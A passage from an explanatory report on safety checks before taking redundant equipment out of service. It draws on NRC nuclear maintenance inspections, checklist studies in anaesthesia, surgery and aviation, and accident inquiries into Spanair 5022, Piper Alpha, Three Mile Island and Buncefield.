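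Under that rule, it isn't surprising that human error accounted for 100% of the added risk in 19 of the 23 events. The study's summary gives an average of 62%, but the results for the individual events average 92%. Neither figure measures how much risk better checks would have removed. The team noted that the share of equipment downtime due to human error, rather than random failure, was unknown.

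All 37 events happened before risk assessments became compulsory in November 2000. The study is good evidence that hidden errors were a serious problem, but it doesn't test whether requiring risk assessments helped.

### Inspections before the 1999 rule

Between July 1996 and July 1998, while risk assessments were still optional, NRC inspectors visited plants to see how they were applying the maintenance rule. At each plant, they reviewed the assessment programme, then checked whether staff had followed it for a sample of maintenance jobs.

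The NRC's senior staff official reported the results in two stages. *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule* (Callan, 1997) covered the first 21 plants, and *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3)* (Callan, 1998) covered the first 50. Subtracting the 1997 totals from the 1998 totals gives the results for the later 29 plants.

| Plants | No weaknesses | Weak programme, no missed assessments found | Missed assessments |
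|---|---|---|---|
| First 21 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Next 29 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| All 50 | 26 | 19 | 5 |

All 50 plants had a risk assessment programme, but the five that missed assessments had either not followed theirs or left gaps in it.

At the Surry plant in Virginia, one reactor had been running since April 1996 with a spray valve unavailable and a leaking pressure relief valve blocked off. Staff assessed later jobs as if both valves were working, and by January 1997 inspectors had found five combinations of outages that nobody had analysed. In one of them, staff had taken the second relief valve out of service while the first was still blocked. Staff knew about the blocked valve, but after several months they were no longer accounting for it when they planned work.

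Surry used a table of outage combinations that analysts had evaluated in advance, but it covered only 12 of the 44 items most important to safety. Schedulers and operators didn't know how limited the table was. Several other plants had similar gaps, and some had no guidance for three or more simultaneous outages.

Risk assessments also did not always cover late changes to planned work. At Cooper in Nebraska, inspectors found 20 jobs that staff had added to weekly schedules without any apparent assessment, though none seemed to create a high risk. At Perry in Ohio, staff had analysed a planned outage of one whole division of safety equipment, but then took a backup cooling system and another pump out of service for urgent work without analysing the new combination.

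Plants that the NRC inspected later did much better. All five plants with missed assessments were among the first 21 inspected, and the chance of this would be about 1% if the order of inspections had been random. The later plants had more time to prepare and could learn from the earlier findings. *Lessons Learned From Maintenance Rule Baseline Inspections* (Wong, Talbot and colleagues, 1999) reviewed all 68 inspections at operating plants and also linked inadequate assessments to the early ones.

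Part of the apparent improvement may reflect a changed definition. In 1997 a "weakness" could be a minor gap in training, whereas the 1998 paper reserved the word for particularly ineffective programmes and for findings with high safety significance or wider implications. But the new definition wouldn't explain why missed assessments disappeared. The improvement also came while assessments were still voluntary, which suggests the prospect of an inspection was enough to change what many plants did.

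These inspections tested whether staff had considered the outages they knew about, and provide very little evidence of whether staff had also looked for unknown faults. Among the 21 plant summaries from 1997, only the one for Palo Verde in Arizona mentions making sure that equipment on the opposite train was not degraded. Staff there did this by analysing plant conditions and reviewing logs. The NRC's executive director had written in 1994 that confidence in the redundant equipment "should be high" during maintenance at power. Travers quoted this when presenting the final rule, but the rule requires a risk assessment and doesn't specify a test.

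### What inspectors look for now

The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), the current inspection procedure, comes closer to looking for hidden faults. When a plant is using a calculated completion time, the procedure suggests that inspectors walk through it to verify that the staff know about any important equipment that is unavailable. During unexpected repairs, inspectors should also verify, when appropriate, that redundant components still work.

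The samples are small. Inspectors must examine at least 10 cases a year at a site with one reactor, and usually at least 12 at a site with two. If a plant skipped one assessment in ten, a random sample of 10 would include no skipped assessments about 35% of the time. If one outage in 100 began with a hidden fault in the remaining train, the sample would include no such outage about 90% of the time. Under the procedure, inspectors must concentrate on riskier work rather than choose at random, which is sensible but prevents anyone from calculating an overall failure rate from their findings.

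A count of official findings would be even harder to interpret. Under the NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), an incorrect assessment is generally minor if correcting it would not have put the job in a higher risk category or required more precautions. A plant could therefore skip many assessments of small jobs without receiving a significant finding. The grades also reflect underestimated risk rather than the number of hidden faults in the plant.

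The NRC's reason for rating these errors is still relevant to silent degradation. A missed assessment may add little risk directly, but it can let a dangerous combination of outages last longer than necessary because nobody has recognised it or taken precautions.

### Diesel generators before and after 1988

In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule on station blackout, the loss of both grid power and emergency generators. Plants had to show they could cope with a blackout for a set period, and they committed to keeping each emergency diesel generator at least 95% or 97.5% reliable. The NRC later compared the results with its expectations.

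Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants in a survey had a formal programme for diesel reliability, and 11 had an average reliability below 95%. Afterwards, every plant had a programme, and three of 102 averaged below 95%. On average, the calculated frequency of core damage from a blackout fell from 42 to 10 in a million per year.

The improvement in diesel reliability is encouraging, although the two figures come from different groups of plants and probably from different methods. The fall in core damage frequency is weaker evidence for entry checks, because it comes from risk models rather than a count of accidents, and many plants had also bought extra power supplies. At one Arkansas reactor, an added generator alone cut the calculated core damage frequency from all causes by more than 40%.

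Data on maintenance outages are more useful here. The NRC used preliminary estimates from Idaho to calculate how often a diesel would be unable to work when needed, with and without counting its time out of service for maintenance and testing while the reactor was at power.

| Plants' reliability target | Unable to work, outages excluded | Unable to work, outages included |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
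| 97.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Outages that staff knew about accounted for about two-thirds of the lost protection in the first group and about a third in the second. About 36 of the 44 plants with the stricter target met it if outages didn't count, but only eight met it if they did.

The NRC had assumed that a diesel generator would be out of service about 0.7% of the time, or two and a half days a year. An earlier analysis of five plants found that raising this share to 2%, about a week, added less than one in a million to the annual core damage frequency. At 4%, about 15 days, the increase could exceed 10 in a million, roughly a third of the average reduction from the blackout rule.

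A plant can therefore have very few hidden faults and still lose a lot of protection by taking equipment out of service too often or for too long. Testing the remaining train doesn't prevent that loss. For these diesels, the parts of an entry check that limit entry and set an allowed time are at least as important as the test.

### Two views of maintenance at power

NEI argued on the industry's behalf in 2001 that well-managed maintenance at power can prevent more downtime than it causes. The NRC accepts that such work has benefits, including a lighter workload during refuelling, but warns in its guidance that plants could inadvertently reduce their safety margins if they do it without proper controls.

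In *Nuclear Maintenance*, Dave Lochbaum (2015), a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes much the same trade-off with more emphasis on the downside. He accepts that maintenance can make idle equipment more reliable, but points out that while the reactor is running, workers now routinely dismantle safety equipment that shows no sign of trouble.

American reactors produced 55% to 60% of their maximum possible output in the mid-1980s and about 90% by 2015. Lochbaum considers maintenance done while reactors are running one of several reasons for the increase. The increase shows why owners find the practice attractive, but it isn't evidence that safety equipment became more or less reliable.

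His recent examples all come from years when assessments were compulsory:

- At Wolf Creek in January 2015, operators meant to disable one of two emergency cooling systems so that workers could maintain two valves. The valves they took out of service disabled both.
- At Monticello in Minnesota in December 2014, a worker testing one emergency diesel adjusted the speed control on the other by mistake. Neither diesel could then have responded properly.
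- Also at Monticello, in August 2014, staff removed one of two systems that filter the control room's air. The other failed 12 minutes after they turned it on.
- At Millstone in Connecticut in May 2014, one of four transmission lines was out for maintenance. A fault on a second line set off a sequence that disconnected the other two, and both reactors shut down.

A different part of an entry check applies to each case. At Wolf Creek, someone needed to identify everything the closed valves would disable. Signs and barriers might have kept the Monticello worker away from the wrong diesel. Running the second filtration system for half an hour before removing the first would probably have revealed the second system's fault, though a five-minute test would not. At Millstone, planners needed to know that a single line couldn't carry the output of both reactors.

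Lochbaum also criticises allowed times that are the same all year. When a tornado cut off Browns Ferry in Alabama from the grid in April 2011, one of its eight diesel generators was out for maintenance, and the other seven started. Tornadoes are common there in spring and rare in autumn and winter, so he considers it imprudent to schedule diesel work in tornado season. This objection to fixed limits is fair, and a risk assessment could account for the season, but only if the staff who prepare it think to do so.

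The cases show that compulsory assessments don't reliably prevent the loss of both trains. They can't show how often this happens, because Lochbaum chose them to illustrate the problem and doesn't say how many outages went well. Lochbaum (2016), in *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, nevertheless calls the rule "the best thing the NRC has done" in his career of nearly 40 years, though he is praising the part that makes plants monitor whether their maintenance works rather than the assessments before each job.

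Both sides agree that maintenance at power reduces availability somewhat in order to improve reliability. They disagree about how well plants manage this tradeoff, and for the diesels, that seems to have varied from plant to plant.

### Why before-and-after figures can't settle the question

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of entry checks by comparing similar plants with and without them. But the NRC made assessments compulsory for all American plants at once, which left no comparison group. By then, nearly all the plants it had inspected were already doing them.

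If equipment became more reliable over this period, any of several other changes could be the cause. Plants added generators and diesel reliability programmes after 1988, started monitoring their maintenance under the 1991 rule, and, as electricity markets changed, did more work while reactors were running. Around 2000, the NRC was also revising how it inspected and rated plants.

Better checks can also make the records look worse. Suppose 100 hidden faults develop at a group of plants in one year and staff find 40 of them. After a reform, only 60 develop in a year, but staff find 48. Hidden faults have fallen by 40%, while recorded faults have risen by 20%. If staff stop looking, recorded faults can fall even as more hidden faults develop.

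Incentives and definitions also affect what staff record. Callan (1997), in *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned*, reported that some plants seemed reluctant to classify failures as preventable by maintenance, even though such a failure wasn't a violation. Some plants also allowed every system the same number of these failures, regardless of how often it had to operate. Two failures may be acceptable in 1,000 starts, but two in 20 starts is a 10% failure rate.

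The diesel records have a similar problem. The NRC compared estimates of diesel reliability at two plants. Reliability was 99% or higher based on the owners' records, but five to seven percentage points lower based on load runs and real demands. The lower estimates mean the diesels failed at least six times as often as the owners' figures implied. Some plants may also have left out failures of the device that connects equipment to the diesel in the right order, because one NRC guide didn't count that device as part of the diesel system.

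The most relevant measure would be how long faults go undetected, but from late 2001 the US indicator of safety system unavailability excluded much of that time.

Despite these problems, some conclusions still hold. Hidden errors contributed to all 37 serious events, so silent degradation was common enough to be worth preventing. Inspections appear to have improved how plants assessed known outages. Neither the inspections nor the event study measured whether testing the remaining train reduces hidden faults, so the case for that rests mainly on the arithmetic of test intervals, and the records don't support any particular percentage reduction.

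Plants could get a better answer by recording the result of every test they run on a remaining train before an outage, including the passes, but they would need a lot of data. In the earlier worked example, a train that staff test monthly has a 0.36% chance of being in a failed state at a random moment, so 1,000 tests before outages would find three or four faults. Researchers would need about 13,000 tests under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new policy had halved the old rate.

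## How often people find hidden faults when they follow a checklist

Researchers can measure what share of hidden faults a check catches by introducing faults themselves, or by watching people at work and counting what they miss. Plant records can't show this share, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Most of this research comes from medicine and aviation, and it concerns routine checks before ordinary surgical operations and flights. None of the studies below tested people who were about to run a system with reduced redundancy.

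The results matter most for the parts of an entry check that depend on someone noticing a problem, such as inspecting valve positions or reading a log. They matter less for tests such as starting a pump, because staff can hardly overlook a pump that fails to start.

### Planted faults in anaesthetic machines

Anaesthesia has the closest equivalent to an entry check. The machine delivers gas and oxygen to a patient who may be unable to breathe unaided, so the anaesthetist should confirm that it works before connecting the patient. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a 24-step checklist for this check.

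*Pre-Anesthesia Checklists To Improve Patient Safety*, by Auerbach, Murff and Islam, found only two experiments that came close to its standard of evidence. In the larger one, published by March and Crowley in 1991, 188 anaesthetists and trainees used their own methods to check an anaesthesia machine with four planted faults. The researchers then planted four different faults and asked them to use the FDA's checklist. On average, participants found only about one fault in four. The checklist raised detection of a fault in the nitrous oxide system from 43% to 65%, but for the other faults it was no better than the participants' own methods.

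The participants knew the study was about finding faults, so they probably looked harder than they would on an ordinary morning. They also used the list second, after practising on the first set of faults. But Auerbach and colleagues point out that the participants' own methods may have resembled the list, which would hide some of its benefit.

Clinicians complained that the 1987 list took too long, and the FDA cut it to 14 steps. Manley and Cuddeford tested the shorter version in 1996 on 22 people at one site. About half of them found fewer than half of the faults, whether or not they used the list. With so few participants, the test could have detected only a very large improvement.

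A more recent German experiment recorded both whether doctors did a check and whether they noticed the fault. Uzun, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Nutzerverhalten bei der Funktionsprüfung des Beatmungsgerätes*, connected the breathing hoses wrongly on a machine in a simulated operating room at Heidelberg and watched 30 doctors prepare to use it. Of these, 28 did the short check that the German anaesthetists' society recommends just before connecting a patient, so an audit of completed checks would have scored the group at 93%. Only one of the 28 noticed the hoses. The group was small, so the true detection rate could be as high as 18%, but that is still poor.

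Uzun and colleagues suspect that the doctors glanced at the connections on the machine without tracing each hose by hand to the patient's end. Some may also have trusted the machine's self-test, which doesn't reliably detect swapped hoses. In a separate survey of 187 anaesthetists, 32% believed the self-test covered the hose connections. When the simulated patient could not be ventilated properly, only 20% of the doctors switched to the separate hand-operated bag, which would have shown whether the problem lay in the machine.

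Built-in tests have since taken over much of the checking, and the FDA's list doesn't work on modern machines that have them, according to *AGM*, a teaching guide from University of Detroit Mercy. But built-in tests can miss faults too. *Automated Machine Checkout Leaves an Internal Gas Leak Undetected* (Eng and Durieux, 2012) describes a machine whose fresh gas supply had disconnected internally without setting off any alarm. Staff had skipped a manual test with an artificial lung that should have exposed the fault.

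If inspectors at a nuclear plant did no better than March and Crowley's participants, a visual check would help only a little. An inspection that found a quarter of hidden faults would lower the chance of a hidden fault in the earlier worked example from 0.36% to 0.27%. Real inspectors might do worse, because they would encounter a fault only about once in 280 checks, whereas every machine in these experiments had at least one.

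### Equipment checks and deaths in the Netherlands

Only one of the anaesthesia studies connects equipment checks with deaths. *Impact of Anesthesia Management Characteristics on Severe Morbidity and Mortality* (Arbous, Meursing and colleagues, 2005) drew on 869,483 anaesthetics in three Dutch provinces in the mid-1990s. It compared 807 patients who died within 24 hours of anaesthesia, or were still in a coma at that point, with 883 patients of similar age and sex who had neither outcome.

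The researchers reported their results as *odds ratios*. A ratio below 1 means a practice was less common among the patients who died or stayed in a coma, after allowing for other differences between the groups.

| Practice | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checking equipment with both a protocol and a checklist | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.95 |
| Documenting the check | 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.92 |

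Because these outcomes were rare, at about nine in 10,000 anaesthetics, a ratio of 0.64 corresponds to a risk about 36% lower.

To explain the difference of a third, Arbous and colleagues suggest that a thorough check may be a sign of an experienced, well-trained team. They did not find that reported equipment failures had contributed to the deaths, which surprised them. If faulty equipment wasn't killing patients, catching more faults can't explain the difference.

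Patients who died or stayed in a coma were also far more likely to have needed urgent surgery (63%, compared with 2% of the others). The researchers adjusted for urgency and for how ill the patients were, but it is hard to adjust fully for such a large difference. Their questionnaire had 200 questions about anaesthetic management, so some associations of this strength could have arisen by chance. One bias probably worked in the opposite direction, because doctors whose patients had died had a reason to report that they had done the check properly. In a letter about the study, Robertson, an American anaesthetist, argued that its method could identify associations but not causes.

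### Why the surgical checklist worked in one study and not in another

Surgical teams use a broader checklist, based on World Health Organization guidelines, which covers communication as well as specific hazards. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item version at eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Their study covered more than 7,600 patients, according to MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of such checklists across the whole province, comparing over 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after.

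The results reported in Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* and Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all* differed widely.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11% | 7% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

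Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the number of operations puts the change in deaths between a rise of about 1% and a fall of about 18%. This range is consistent with a modest benefit but rules out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

One proposed explanation is that many Ontario hospitals officially adopted the checklist without actually following it. In an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the hospitals' own claims of near-perfect compliance. Staff often know a procedure but do not carry it out. A survey of surgical teams in Zhongshan, China, *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, found that staff scored 76% on a test of the pre-operation check but carried it out only 45% of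 the time.

Poor adherence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Patient Safety Solutions notes that the eight hospitals improved even though their staff didn't complete every item. Perhaps the campaign to introduce the checklist changed how people worked together, and that mattered more than the list itself. Urbach suggested in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* that hospitals are motivated to use a checklist they develop themselves, while a mandate may not produce the same commitment.

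Ontario's death rate before the checklist was also lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, so Ontario may have had fewer preventable deaths. Both studies have the same weakness as the before-and-after figures from nuclear plants.

A team can also complete every item and still miss an error. Uzun and colleagues describe an experiment across 1,800 operations in which surgeons occasionally read out a wrong detail during the final check, such as the wrong patient's name or the wrong side of the body. Somebody objected in 54% of these cases. The experiment measured objections, so some team members may have noticed an error and kept quiet.

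Research has been no more encouraging on a narrower checklist, which covers the equipment and preparations doctors need before inserting a breathing tube. A systematic review, *Association of Checklist Use in Endotracheal Intubation With Clinically Important Outcomes*, pooled five studies covering 2,095 patients and found almost the same death rate with the checklist as without it (risk ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.18). In a later before-and-after study, *Impact of Checklist Implementation on Endotracheal Intubation‐Related Complications in Critically Ill Adults*, deaths within 30 days fell from 42% to 22%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, severity of illness and other conditions.

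Death rates are a crude measure of how well a checklist finds faults. Patients die for many reasons that no checklist could reveal, so a checklist could catch many more faults and barely change the death rate.

### What an observer saw in the cockpit

Pilots have used checklists for much longer than surgeons. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes how pilots use them on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He counted 899, about 15 per flight. Given how many items a crew handles, that was probably well under 1% of the opportunities for a mistake.

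Of these deviations, 194 involved checklists. In 43 of them, a pilot answered an item without looking, answered before looking, or reported a setting as correct when it was wrong. One captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. Dismukes and Berman think some of these pilots were "looking without seeing". A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on hundreds of flights may look straight at it and see what they expect. Failing to look almost never has a visible consequence, so the habit of looking can weaken without the pilot realising.

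Crews corrected only 18% of all deviations. They did best with mistakes that had visible effects, correcting 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems. When a pilot omitted a required verification, which leaves no sign on the instruments, someone corrected it in one of 113 cases.

The 18% figure probably understates how well pilots catch serious mistakes. Berman recorded trivial deviations that other observers would have ignored, and the crew may have noticed some of them and judged them not worth mentioning. Two earlier studies that Dismukes and Berman cite reported rates of 36% on real flights and 63% in a simulator. Berman was also the only observer, so nobody could test whether another would have recorded the same deviations.

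In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no apparent effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while about 9% put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system. Occasionally the result is an accident. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist failed to catch the omission.

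### Why a second checker is not independent of the first

A common remedy for missed faults is a check by a second person, similar to the independent verification that the NRC ordered at Beaver Valley. If each checker misses half of all faults and their misses are independent, together they will miss only a quarter.

That is too optimistic even when the two never speak to each other, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Suppose half of all faults are obvious, and any checker misses them 10% of the time. The other half are subtle, and any checker misses them 90% of the time. Each checker still misses half overall, but together they miss:

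(0.5 × 0.1²) + (0.5 × 0.9²) = 0.41

Together, the two checkers miss 41% of the faults. The second finds only 18% of what the first missed, because most of the remaining faults are subtle. In general, the chance that both miss a fault is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across faults, which here is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The variance is zero only if all faults are equally hard to find. Its effect is much like that of common-cause failure in pumps.

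In practice the checkers also influence each other. Someone who sees a colleague's signature expects to find everything in order and may look less carefully. The first checker may also be less careful, knowing that another check will follow.

Rank adds to the problem. First officers who were monitoring pointed out 12% of the flying captain's deviations, while captains who were monitoring corrected 28% of the first officer's. The observations can't show whether first officers noticed less or were more reluctant to speak. In earlier simulator research, pilots of both ranks who had stayed silent most often said they had seen the error but thought it too minor to mention.

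An automatic alert can weaken a human check in the same way. When an aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, the monitoring pilot should call this out just before an automatic chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often by making it only after the chime had prompted them. If someone had set the altitude wrongly and the chime didn't sound, a pilot who had come to rely on it might not make the call at all.

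### Changes that make faults easier to notice

The simplest improvement is to ask for an answer that a person can't give without looking. At one airline, the item "Pressurization" had the reply "Checked", which was meant to cover four switches and two sets of readings. Dismukes and Berman suggest splitting up such items and requiring the pilot to read out the actual value. Similarly, a worker at a nuclear plant could write down the pressure on a gauge instead of ticking a box. But splitting items makes the list longer, which gives people more chances to skip something.

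Physical actions can also slow people down. Some pilots point at a new altitude setting while the other pilot reads it back, and Uzun and colleagues expect that anaesthetists would find swapped hoses if they traced each one by hand. A second checker is likely to add more by using a different method from the first. Two people reading the same valve indicator will both be wrong if it is stuck, and a fault that is hard to see may be easy to detect by touch or by running the equipment.

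Managers can schedule checks away from busy periods and make it easier for junior staff to object. Some captains begin a flight by telling the first officer that they expect to make errors and want to hear about them. Some electronic checklists can sense whether a switch is in the right position and show the crew only the remaining items. They can't sense every item, and crews may come to rely on them too much.

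Dismukes and Berman based most of these proposals on what they saw and what psychologists know about attention, and did not test them. Only one of their 60 flights had an electronic checklist, so they couldn't compare error rates with and without one. The FDA's shorter list saved time, but people did not find measurably more faults with it, so a revision that seems sensible may not work.

They also recommend planting errors during training, for instance by having an instructor quietly ask one pilot to make a mistake that the other should catch. This gives people feedback that routine checks rarely provide. It also lets an organisation measure how often its staff detect faults, provided they don't know which checks contain a planted fault and someone removes all the planted faults afterwards.

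## Accidents in which an entry check was missing or failed

An accident inquiry can show exactly where a check failed, which inspections and experiments rarely do. The four accidents in this section involve four kinds of failure: a wrong diagnosis, information that didn't reach the people who needed it, equipment that nobody restored, and a degraded state that nobody knew existed.

### Spanair flight 5022: a fault switched off without a diagnosis

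On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed seconds after taking off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that allow an aircraft to fly slowly. A take-off warning should have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but it did not.

An hour earlier, the same crew had turned back from the runway because an outside temperature sensor was reading about 100 °C. The sensor has a heater that prevents icing in flight and should be off on the ground. According to *Report A-032/2008*, which Spain's air accident investigators (CIAIAC) approved in 2011, the mechanics confirmed that the heater was on and found an entry in the airline's minimum equipment list that allowed flights with the heater inoperative for up to ten days, provided no icing was expected. They pulled the heater's circuit breaker, and the captain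 accepted the aircraft.

Under Spanair's procedures, staff were to try to fix a fault before turning to the list, although European rules did not require this. The mechanics didn't consult the aircraft's maintenance manual, whose diagrams showed that a relay called R2-5 switches the heater off on the ground. The same relay signals to the take-off warning system that the aircraft is on the ground, and the warning can't sound without that signal.

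The heater had come on at the wrong time six times in three days. Two earlier crews had reported it, but mechanics in Madrid and Barcelona couldn't reproduce the fault. Neither mechanic checked the company's database, which showed that colleagues had fixed the same problem in May by replacing R2-5.

Experts disagreed about whether the list entry applied. CIAIAC considered a heater that runs at the wrong time to be inoperative, but Boeing, the FAA and Spain's aviation safety agency considered it operative because it was producing heat.

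CIAIAC could not establish that the relay caused both faults, which would mean that the mechanics had switched off the only symptom of the failed warning system. Investigators examined the recovered relay three times and found that the heater's contacts had at some point fused together and then separated, which would explain the intermittent heating. But the warning system uses a different set of contacts in the relay, and these still worked when investigators clamped the heater's contacts together.

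A broken relay coil or a loss of power to the relay would have disabled both systems. On a similar aircraft, disconnecting the relay's power silenced the warning and heated the sensor. But the coil from the crashed aircraft worked, and the flight data suggested that it had been receiving power. Investigators couldn't rule out some other causes, because the crash and fire had destroyed much of the wiring and damaged the throttle switches that activate the warning. CIAIAC listed the warning's failure to sound as a contributing factor but did not determine its cause.

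The inquiry established that pulling the heater's breaker had no effect on the warning. Fixing the heater would not necessarily have restored the warning. The most useful check would have been a test of the warning itself, which Spanair required only before the first flight of the day. In 1987, after a similar crash in Detroit, the manufacturer had recommended testing it before every flight.

None of the six heater malfunctions happened before the first flight of the day. If the same intermittent fault also disabled the warning, the daily test would have missed it every time. The equipment list was inconsistent, since its entry for a parking brake indicator required a test of the take-off warning but its entry for the heater did not.

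CIAIAC attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who missed several chances to notice that the flaps were not set. The captain interrupted one checklist at the flaps item by asking the first officer to request permission to taxi. During the final checklist, the first officer read out "eleven", the intended flap setting, while the flight recorder showed zero. This closely resembles the "looking without seeing" that Dismukes and Berman described on ordinary flights. COPAC, the Spanish pilots' professional body, argued in its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that CIAIAC's report failed to meet the purpose of an accident investigation.

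In October 2008, European regulators required a test of the warning before every flight on this family of aircraft. The FAA at first only recommended following the manufacturer's advice. CIAIAC asked the FAA to require the test too, and to add a test of the warning to the list entries for the sensor and its heater.

### Piper Alpha: two permits for one pump

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One normally ran while the other was on standby. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, summarises evidence that staff had decided to shut down pump A because of vibration in its drive coupling. On 6 July 1988, while pump B kept running, another crew removed pump A's pressure relief valve for recertification and loosely fitted a blank metal disc over the opening.

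The two jobs had separate permits with no cross-references. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, the valve crew hadn't finished by the end of the shift. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators that the valve was still missing. At the shift change, staff discussed the pump but not the valve, and nobody had recorded the valve job in the control room or maintenance logs.

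The written procedure required supervisors to hand permits to the responsible operator in person, and operators were supposed to inspect the site before suspending a job, but staff often did neither.

Pump B stopped at about 9:45 p.m. and would not restart. Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha what have we learned* considers it reasonable that the operators thought of using pump A, since its overhaul had not begun and its known problem was not especially serious. They knew about the pump permit but not the valve permit. JPT's *Process safety thirty years after Piper Alpha disaster* explains that they couldn't readily see that the valve was missing because it belonged in another part of the platform.

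When the operators started pump A, condensate probably leaked around the disc, which nobody had pressure-tested, and then exploded. Little physical evidence survived, so the inquiry relied heavily on witnesses for this explanation. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

Taking pump A out of service was safe enough while pump B was running. The failure came when the operators returned pump A to service after dealing with only one of its two open permits. The platform organised its permits by job, and staff had probably filed these two in different places, one in the control room and the other in the safety office. A register organised by equipment would have listed both jobs under pump A.

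Staff had also deliberately degraded the platform's fire protection that evening by switching its diesel fire pumps to manual. They did this because divers were in the water, and a pump that started automatically might have sucked a diver towards its intake. But after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. The company's own policy didn't require such a broad precaution, and a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice.

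The entry check for the fire pumps should have established how someone would start them during a fire. If the plan was for a person to walk to them, the platform had no reliable substitute for the automatic start. Even with the pumps running, the water might not have been enough, because tests in May 1988 had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the area where the fire was worst.

The permit system had degraded without managers noticing. Signatures and gas test results were often missing, but the person who monitored the system reported no problems, and managers took this to mean it was working. They had reason to look more closely, because a senior technician had complained about the system that year and the company had pleaded guilty in a case about a worker's death to which a permit problem had contributed.

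Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE. Besides safety cases, he called for operators to lock and tag isolation valves, and to keep equipment isolated until the work was complete enough for staff to sign off the permit and return the equipment to operation. Under that rule, pump A would have stayed unavailable while the valve permit was suspended overnight. In Hansard's *Offshore installations*, a minister told Parliament that Cullen considered a single permit system for the whole industry neither necessary nor practicable.

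### Three Mile Island: two closed valves

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor was at 97% power. Three emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, as designed, but none of their water reached the steam generators because a valve in each of the two supply lines was closed.

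Staff had closed both valves two days earlier to test the pumps and should have reopened them afterwards. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island considered it possible that they never did, but couldn't rule out that someone had reopened the valves and then closed them again by mistake, either before the accident or in its first moments. The usual account, that staff forgot to reopen them, is therefore plausible but unproven.

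The degraded state during the test was badly planned. The NRC's investigators found that the written procedure required staff to close both valves at once, although the plant's operating limits didn't allow them to disable the whole emergency feedwater system at power. Staff could therefore remove all the redundancy by following the procedure correctly. Testing one line at a time would have limited the damage if staff forgot to reopen a valve.

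Lights on the control panel showed that both valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and according to Physics Today, nobody knows why the operators missed the other. More than 50 alarms were normally lit in the control room, and staff did not systematically check valve positions when shifts changed. An operator discovered the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them.

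The Commission concluded that the eight-minute loss of emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome. The reactor was damaged because a different valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut it back. The closed feedwater valves did add to the operators' confusion while they looked for the main problem.

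Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that a plant can lose all of a safety function after a routine test, but it does little to show that such a loss causes a disaster. The consequences might have been worse if the operators had taken much longer to find the valves, or if the first fault had been different.

Regulators nevertheless acted on the failed restoration as well as on the main causes. Besides the 1979 requirement to verify redundant equipment before removing a safety system from service, the NRC told plants to introduce shift-change checklists and independent verification of valve positions. It also required control rooms to display emergency feedwater flow. A flow reading is harder to misinterpret than a valve light because it shows whether water is getting through.

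### Buncefield: a switch that nobody knew was disabled

Tank 912, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, had two main protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the control room how full the tank was and triggered alarms as the level rose. An independent high-level switch was meant to stop the delivery if the petrol rose too high.

Early on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank. The alarms used the same gauge reading, so they didn't sound. The switch didn't respond when the petrol reached it, and the tank began to overflow at about 5:37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded at 6:01, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was a Sunday morning and few people were at work nearby.

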